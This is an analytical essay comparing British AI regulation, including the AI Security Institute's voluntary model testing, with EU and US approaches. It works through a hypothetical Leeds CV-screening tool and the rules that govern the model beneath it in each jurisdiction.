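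Hüsch's January 2025 criticism therefore accurately described the government's priorities at the time, but it would not fit Burnham's, because safety is back near the top of the agenda. But ministers now use the term more narrowly than she did in 2023, mostly to mean security and loss of control.

### Whether testing is enough

Much of what Burnham proposed still depends on companies agreeing to it. He asked them to be transparent and offered AISI's help with independent evaluation. In October, Narayan had sensibly told developers that they should "not release the system" if they could not adequately control the risks, but no minister could have enforced this advice.

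AISI's reliance on companies' consent also affects what it can safely say. Publicity is its strongest means of pressure, but a company that dislikes a critical report can be slower to share its next model. This gives AISI a motive to soften its criticism, though there is no public evidence that it has done so. Byrne raised a related problem with Burnham, complaining that Anthropic had redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence on how it used AI to keep AI safe.

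The best defence of the voluntary system is that it has worked. AISI sees leading models early, and its engineers need the cooperation of the people who built them, which a court order would not secure. Cavanaugh and Camilleri admire the institute but say that its access has been "under threat". The arrangement works while relations are good, but it gives little protection when a company is in a hurry or the US government tells it not to cooperate.

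The cyber bill may fill part of the gap. Burnham has promised to pass it, and Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) reports that the Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November. Smith says the AI clause could apply to a developer when an energy company or a data centre uses its model, because the developer then counts as a critical supplier. But AISI most needs to see a model before it leaves the laboratory, when it has no such customers.

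A power to block releases would be harder to use than its supporters sometimes suggest. AISI admits that nobody can yet prove that safety methods will work on more powerful systems, so an official who had to certify a model as safe would often be guessing. Requiring companies to give AISI access before release and to report serious incidents would not depend on officials certifying that a model is safe. Companies would still make the final decision on release, but they could no longer refuse AISI access.

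## How the UK compares with the EU and the US

Hüsch told MPs on the Foreign Affairs Committee in October 2023 that comparisons of AI policy exaggerated the differences between the EU, the US and China. Such comparisons tend to associate the EU with rights, the US with innovation and China with control. The EU also cares about innovation and the US about human rights, she said, and the approaches are "not as extreme as we perhaps might like to think". She had heard similar talk about the internet, which experts had for years expected to split into national networks. This mostly hadn't happened, apart from cases such as China's blocking of foreign websites.

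Her remark about the US was more accurate in 2023 than it is now. Six days after the hearing, President Biden signed an executive order on AI that covered civil rights as well as safety. Trump revoked it in January 2025. That August, Hüsch described his administration as committed to light-touch regulation even where its allies worried about safety. American concern for rights in AI law now comes mainly from the states.

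Her remark about the EU has held up better. The EU AI Act, which became law in 2024, sets duties according to the risk of each use. Cosmina Dorobantu, in *EU and UK approaches to AI regulation*, describes four levels of risk. Spam filters carry no new duties, chatbots must identify themselves as machines, high-risk systems carry many obligations, and a few uses, such as social scoring, are banned. European lawmakers have since worried about the cost of these rules. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI", postponed the high-risk duties by 16 months for uses such as hiring and by a year for AI inside regulated products.

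Dorobantu, of the Alan Turing Institute, argued in 2024 that the British and European approaches were "slowly converging towards a healthy middle". Both regulate according to risk, the EU had added some guidance for particular sectors, and the UK was building a central function to coordinate its regulators. She also took the white paper's promise not to legislate "initially" as a sign that a law might follow. No such law has followed, so most of the change since then has come from the EU.

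### Technical standards and China

Hüsch saw no chance of a global AI treaty in the near future, but she thought technical standards could keep different countries' systems compatible. Such standards let phones work abroad. Negotiators tend to politicise standards less because they look technical, though Hüsch warned that they are "never free of values".

A standard for testing hiring software would illustrate her point. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for jobs, and the software shortlists 50 of the men and 35 of the women. The women's rate is 70% of the men's. Under a rule of thumb in US federal guidelines from 1978, a ratio below 80% is evidence of discrimination, so the software would fail. A different standard might require only that the software predict job performance equally well for both sexes, and the same software could pass. An engineer can calculate either measure, but choosing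 between them means deciding what counts as fair.

Standards have turned out to matter even more than Hüsch suggested. The European Union gave delays to the standards as one reason for the Omnibus, because companies faced duties for high-risk AI systems without the technical specifications that would help them comply. Hüsch had rightly urged the UK to fund and staff its work in standards bodies properly, and praised the standards hub it had set up. The British Standards Institution kept its membership of the European standards organisations after Brexit, so British experts can help write the standards for the EU's AI Act even though Britain had no vote on it.

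Brendan O'Hara asked Hüsch what democracies should do if China wrote the rules and poorer countries accepted them. "I wouldn't be so passive," she replied. China had moved first, but its rules covered specific matters such as deepfakes and generative AI. The week before, it had also announced a global AI governance initiative, whose language about sovereign equality would appeal to many states. British ministers could agree to much of this language, since they too want to limit risks while allowing innovation. But China counts threats to social order and to the stability of the regime as risks. Hüsch proposed giving vague principles specific content so that other countries could see the differences.

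The advice applies rather awkwardly to the UK. An employer cannot work out from "fairness", one of the white paper's five principles, whether a ratio of 35 women to 50 men is acceptable. The UK would be more persuasive abroad if its regulators had answered more questions of this kind.

### The five-factor model

In her August 2025 paper, Hüsch proposed five factors that make a country a leader in AI: economic power and a strong private sector, innovation and thought leadership, adoption, regulation and governance, and tech diplomacy. The factors overlap, and she does not give them equal importance.

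Economic power comes first, and no middle power can match the US, which hosts about three quarters of the world's AI supercomputer performance. Middle powers have somewhat more room to compete on innovation, since useful advances can come from smaller, specialised or cheaper models. Hüsch cites the Chinese model DeepSeek, while noting that experts disagree about how innovative it was. A country can also do well by adopting AI quickly. Estonia has an advantage because its public services are already digital, but a country that only adopts AI remains a consumer of other people's technology. Diplomacy can win allies and influence, though she considers it fragile unless backed by something like China's manufacturing power.

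Hüsch argued that nobody had yet regulated AI convincingly. The EU is seen as the leader, but it was still clarifying its AI Act while the US pressed it to abandon the accompanying code of practice. The US preferred a light touch, Japan relied on voluntary principles and sectoral rules, and the UK was still working out its balance. She concluded that there was a gap in international best practice for regulation that also allows innovation, and that a country that filled it could offer developers "regulatory stability" and attract them to its jurisdiction.

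Hüsch's argument that assurance can build public confidence in AI is about adoption. Together, the two points mean that a country with good rules might gain both developers and users.

This is a useful checklist, but without weights or measurements it can't be used to rank two countries, or to estimate how much good regulation in the UK would make up for a shortage of computing power. Hüsch names no developer that moved somewhere for its stable rules, and no country where assurance raised adoption. The two benefits may also conflict. Developers can find a rule attractive because it requires little of them, which is a poor reason for the public to trust it.

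### The Paris declaration

Hüsch's main example of the weakness of diplomacy is the Paris AI summit of February 2025, where the UK and the US both declined to sign the final declaration. She wrote that the British refusal "was seen as a strong concession" to keep the new Trump administration happy. She did not say who saw it that way, but she evidently found the view plausible, because she used it as evidence that outside pressure can override tech diplomacy.

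The government gave two other reasons, which Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh quotes in his RUSI commentary on the summit: the declaration "didn't provide enough practical clarity on global governance" and did not deal sufficiently with harder questions of national security. Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had no obvious motive to defend the government, called the leaked draft vague and fluffy. He also cites a report in *The Times* that the Americans had insisted on leaving out existential risk, the environmental impact of AI and the United Nations. Observers mostly attributed the American refusal to the declaration's language on diversity and inclusion, to which the UK had not publicly objected.

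The official explanation for Britain's refusal to sign the declaration is believable, and it resembles Hüsch's own complaint about vague principles. But governments often sign vague declarations, and this one was not binding. Britain did sign statements on sustainability and cyber security at the same summit, though, which it would not have done if it only wanted to please Trump. Wanting to avoid an early quarrel with Washington probably made it easier to refuse, but there is no public evidence that this was the deciding reason.

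### One hiring tool under three systems

Suppose a small company in Leeds sells software that reads CVs, scores applicants and gives recruiters a ranked list, which they are free to overrule. The software runs on a general-purpose model from an American developer. The rules for the tool and for the model are different in each place:

| | The screening tool | The model beneath it |
|---|---|---|
| UK | The ICO and the equality regulator, under data protection and equality law already in force | No regulator; AISI has tested models by agreement since 2023 |
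| EU | National authorities, with high-risk duties from 2 December 2027 | The AI Office, with duties since August 2025 and fines since August 2026 |
| US | The federal employment regulator, states and cities, under discrimination law dating from 1964 and newer local rules | No binding federal duty to test; California has required safety disclosures since January 2026 |

In Britain the company can sell the tool without anyone's permission. The employer must comply with the Equality Act 2010, and a rejected applicant can take a discrimination claim to a tribunal. Since February 2026 the Data (Use and Access) Act has given employers more freedom to let software decide alone, provided they tell applicants, let them contest the result and offer a human review. These safeguards don't apply if a recruiter seriously considers each application, because the software hasn't then decided alone.

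In November 2024 the ICO reported on its audits of tools like this one. Some let recruiters filter out candidates with protected characteristics, while others guessed people's gender and ethnicity from their names. The ICO made almost 300 recommendations, which the companies accepted in full or in part. This is decent support for Hüsch's claim that existing law can deal with bias, although the companies had agreed to the audits.

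In the EU, the tool is clearly high-risk. The EU AI Act's *Annex III* lists systems that "analyse and filter job applications" or evaluate candidates. According to the European Commission's *Employment* page of examples, the tool is high-risk even though recruiters can overrule its ranking, because the ranking is still a primary input to the decision. Software that only schedules interviews or checks whether a lawyer belongs to the bar is not subject to the high-risk duties. These distinctions could still change slightly, since the Commission's guidelines were only a draft when the law firm DLA Piper summarised them in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* in June 2026.

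From December 2027, the Leeds company will have to manage the tool's risks, use suitable data, keep technical records and design the tool so that people can oversee it. The company will check its own compliance before selling the tool, as even the EU does not require a regulator to approve hiring software in advance. The employer will have to put a competent person in charge of oversight and tell applicants about the tool. A national authority will supervise the company. If the American developer sold its own hiring tool, the Commission's AI Office would supervise that developer instead, because the Omnibus gives the office sole charge of most systems whose provider also made the model.

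The Omnibus also exempts the company's tool from the high-risk duties until the company significantly changes the design, provided it puts the tool on the EU market before 2 December 2027. That could tempt vendors to rush their releases. But the exemption may not last long for software built on frontier models, since replacing the underlying model might well count as a significant change.

Until the new duties start, a rejected applicant in Paris relies mostly on discrimination and data protection law, much like an applicant in Leeds. However, the EU already requires AI interviewers to disclose that they are machines, under the transparency rules in the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

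American protection depends heavily on where the applicant lives. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids discrimination in hiring, including practices that unintentionally disadvantage a group without good reason. Hiring software usually discriminates in this way. But in April 2025 Trump told federal agencies to give such cases low priority, so applicants increasingly have to sue for themselves. Derek Mobley is suing in California. He says software from Workday helped employers reject him for more than 100 jobs. In May 2025 a judge let him pursue his age discrimination claim on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over.

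Some states and cities go further. Since July 2023, New York City has enforced a law that requires a yearly independent bias audit of hiring software, a published summary and notice to candidates. But it covers only tools whose score outweighs the other criteria or overrides a human's conclusion, so the Leeds company's tool might be exempt there even though it is high-risk under EU law. Since January 2026, Illinois has forbidden employers to use AI that has a discriminatory effect and required them to tell applicants when they use AI. Colorado passed a broader law in 2024 but postponed it before it took effect. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, though the order can't repeal those laws.

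### Who regulates the model

The Leeds company did not train the model and may know little about its flaws. EU law gives it some help. Every provider of a general-purpose model must supply documentation to the businesses that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. Providers of the most advanced models must also address large-scale risks, which the European Commission says include cyber attacks, loss of control and threats to fundamental rights. Soares (2026) explains in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that these duties began in 2025, but the Commission could not investigate or fine providers until 2 August 2026.

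The AI Office can now demand documents, obtain access to a model and order a provider to reduce its risks, while AISI has none of these powers. The maximum EU fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

The US federal government relies on voluntary testing, as Britain does, but California has binding rules. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state. The penalty for a violation can reach $1 million. The law does not give California the right to test models, and it would not help a woman whom the Leeds company's software ranked too low. New York State has passed a similar law, which takes effect in January 2027.

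Britain sits between the EU's planned duties and the uneven American rules on hiring tools, but it is at the permissive end on frontier models. Although AISI may well understand these models better than officials in Brussels or Sacramento do, developers have more binding safety obligations in California than in Britain.

### Is the middle an advantage?

Hüsch claimed that a country that found the right balance could gain an advantage, but she did not say that Britain had found it. There are two good reasons to doubt that it has.

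British companies often have to follow EU rules anyway. Szczepański (2024) told members of the European Parliament in *The United Kingdom and artificial intelligence* that the Act covers UK firms that operate in the EU and those whose systems produce output that has an effect there. Faegre Drinker's *Draft Commission Guidelines on High-Risk AI* says that a UK company may fall directly under the Act if its hiring tool assesses candidates based in the EU. A single client in Dublin could therefore bring the Leeds company under the Act. The company could maintain a lighter version for British customers, but two versions cost money, so it may prefer to sell the European one everywhere. Szczepański adds that parts of the Act may even apply directly in Northern Ireland under the post-Brexit Windsor Framework.

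This doesn't remove the advantage. A start-up can find its first customers in Britain and take on the European duties once it can afford them. That helps small firms, but it is a much smaller benefit than attracting AI innovators from abroad, as Hüsch envisages.

The other objection is that a law ministers promise but never publish gives nobody stability. In July 2024 the Centre for European Reform (2024) reported that Labour would follow the EU and start designing a British AI law. Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook* (2026) noted that the King's Speech in May 2026 listed 37 bills but mentioned no further regulation of AI. Ministers have instead sought new powers through a cyber security bill. A developer deciding in 2024 whether to open a laboratory in London could not have predicted any of this with much confidence.

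The EU and the US haven't offered much stability either. The EU published the Omnibus on 24 July 2026, nine days before the high-risk duties for hiring tools were due to begin. Companies that had gambled on a delay did better than those that had spent money to prepare on time. In the US, Biden's executive order lasted less than 15 months, and the Trump administration is now attacking the state laws that remain. British rules for hiring software have changed less than those in the EU or the US, but that is because ministers kept putting off a decision, and an investor can't count on that continuing.

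The reach of EU law also weakens the case against a British law on frontier models. Developers that sell in the EU already have to document their models, manage the most serious risks and give the AI Office access when it uses its powers. If Britain asked for the same documents and similar access, a second regulator would inspect these developers, but they would have few new safety duties. A developer could still refuse, but it would be harder to cite cost as the reason, since it would already have done most of the work for the EU.
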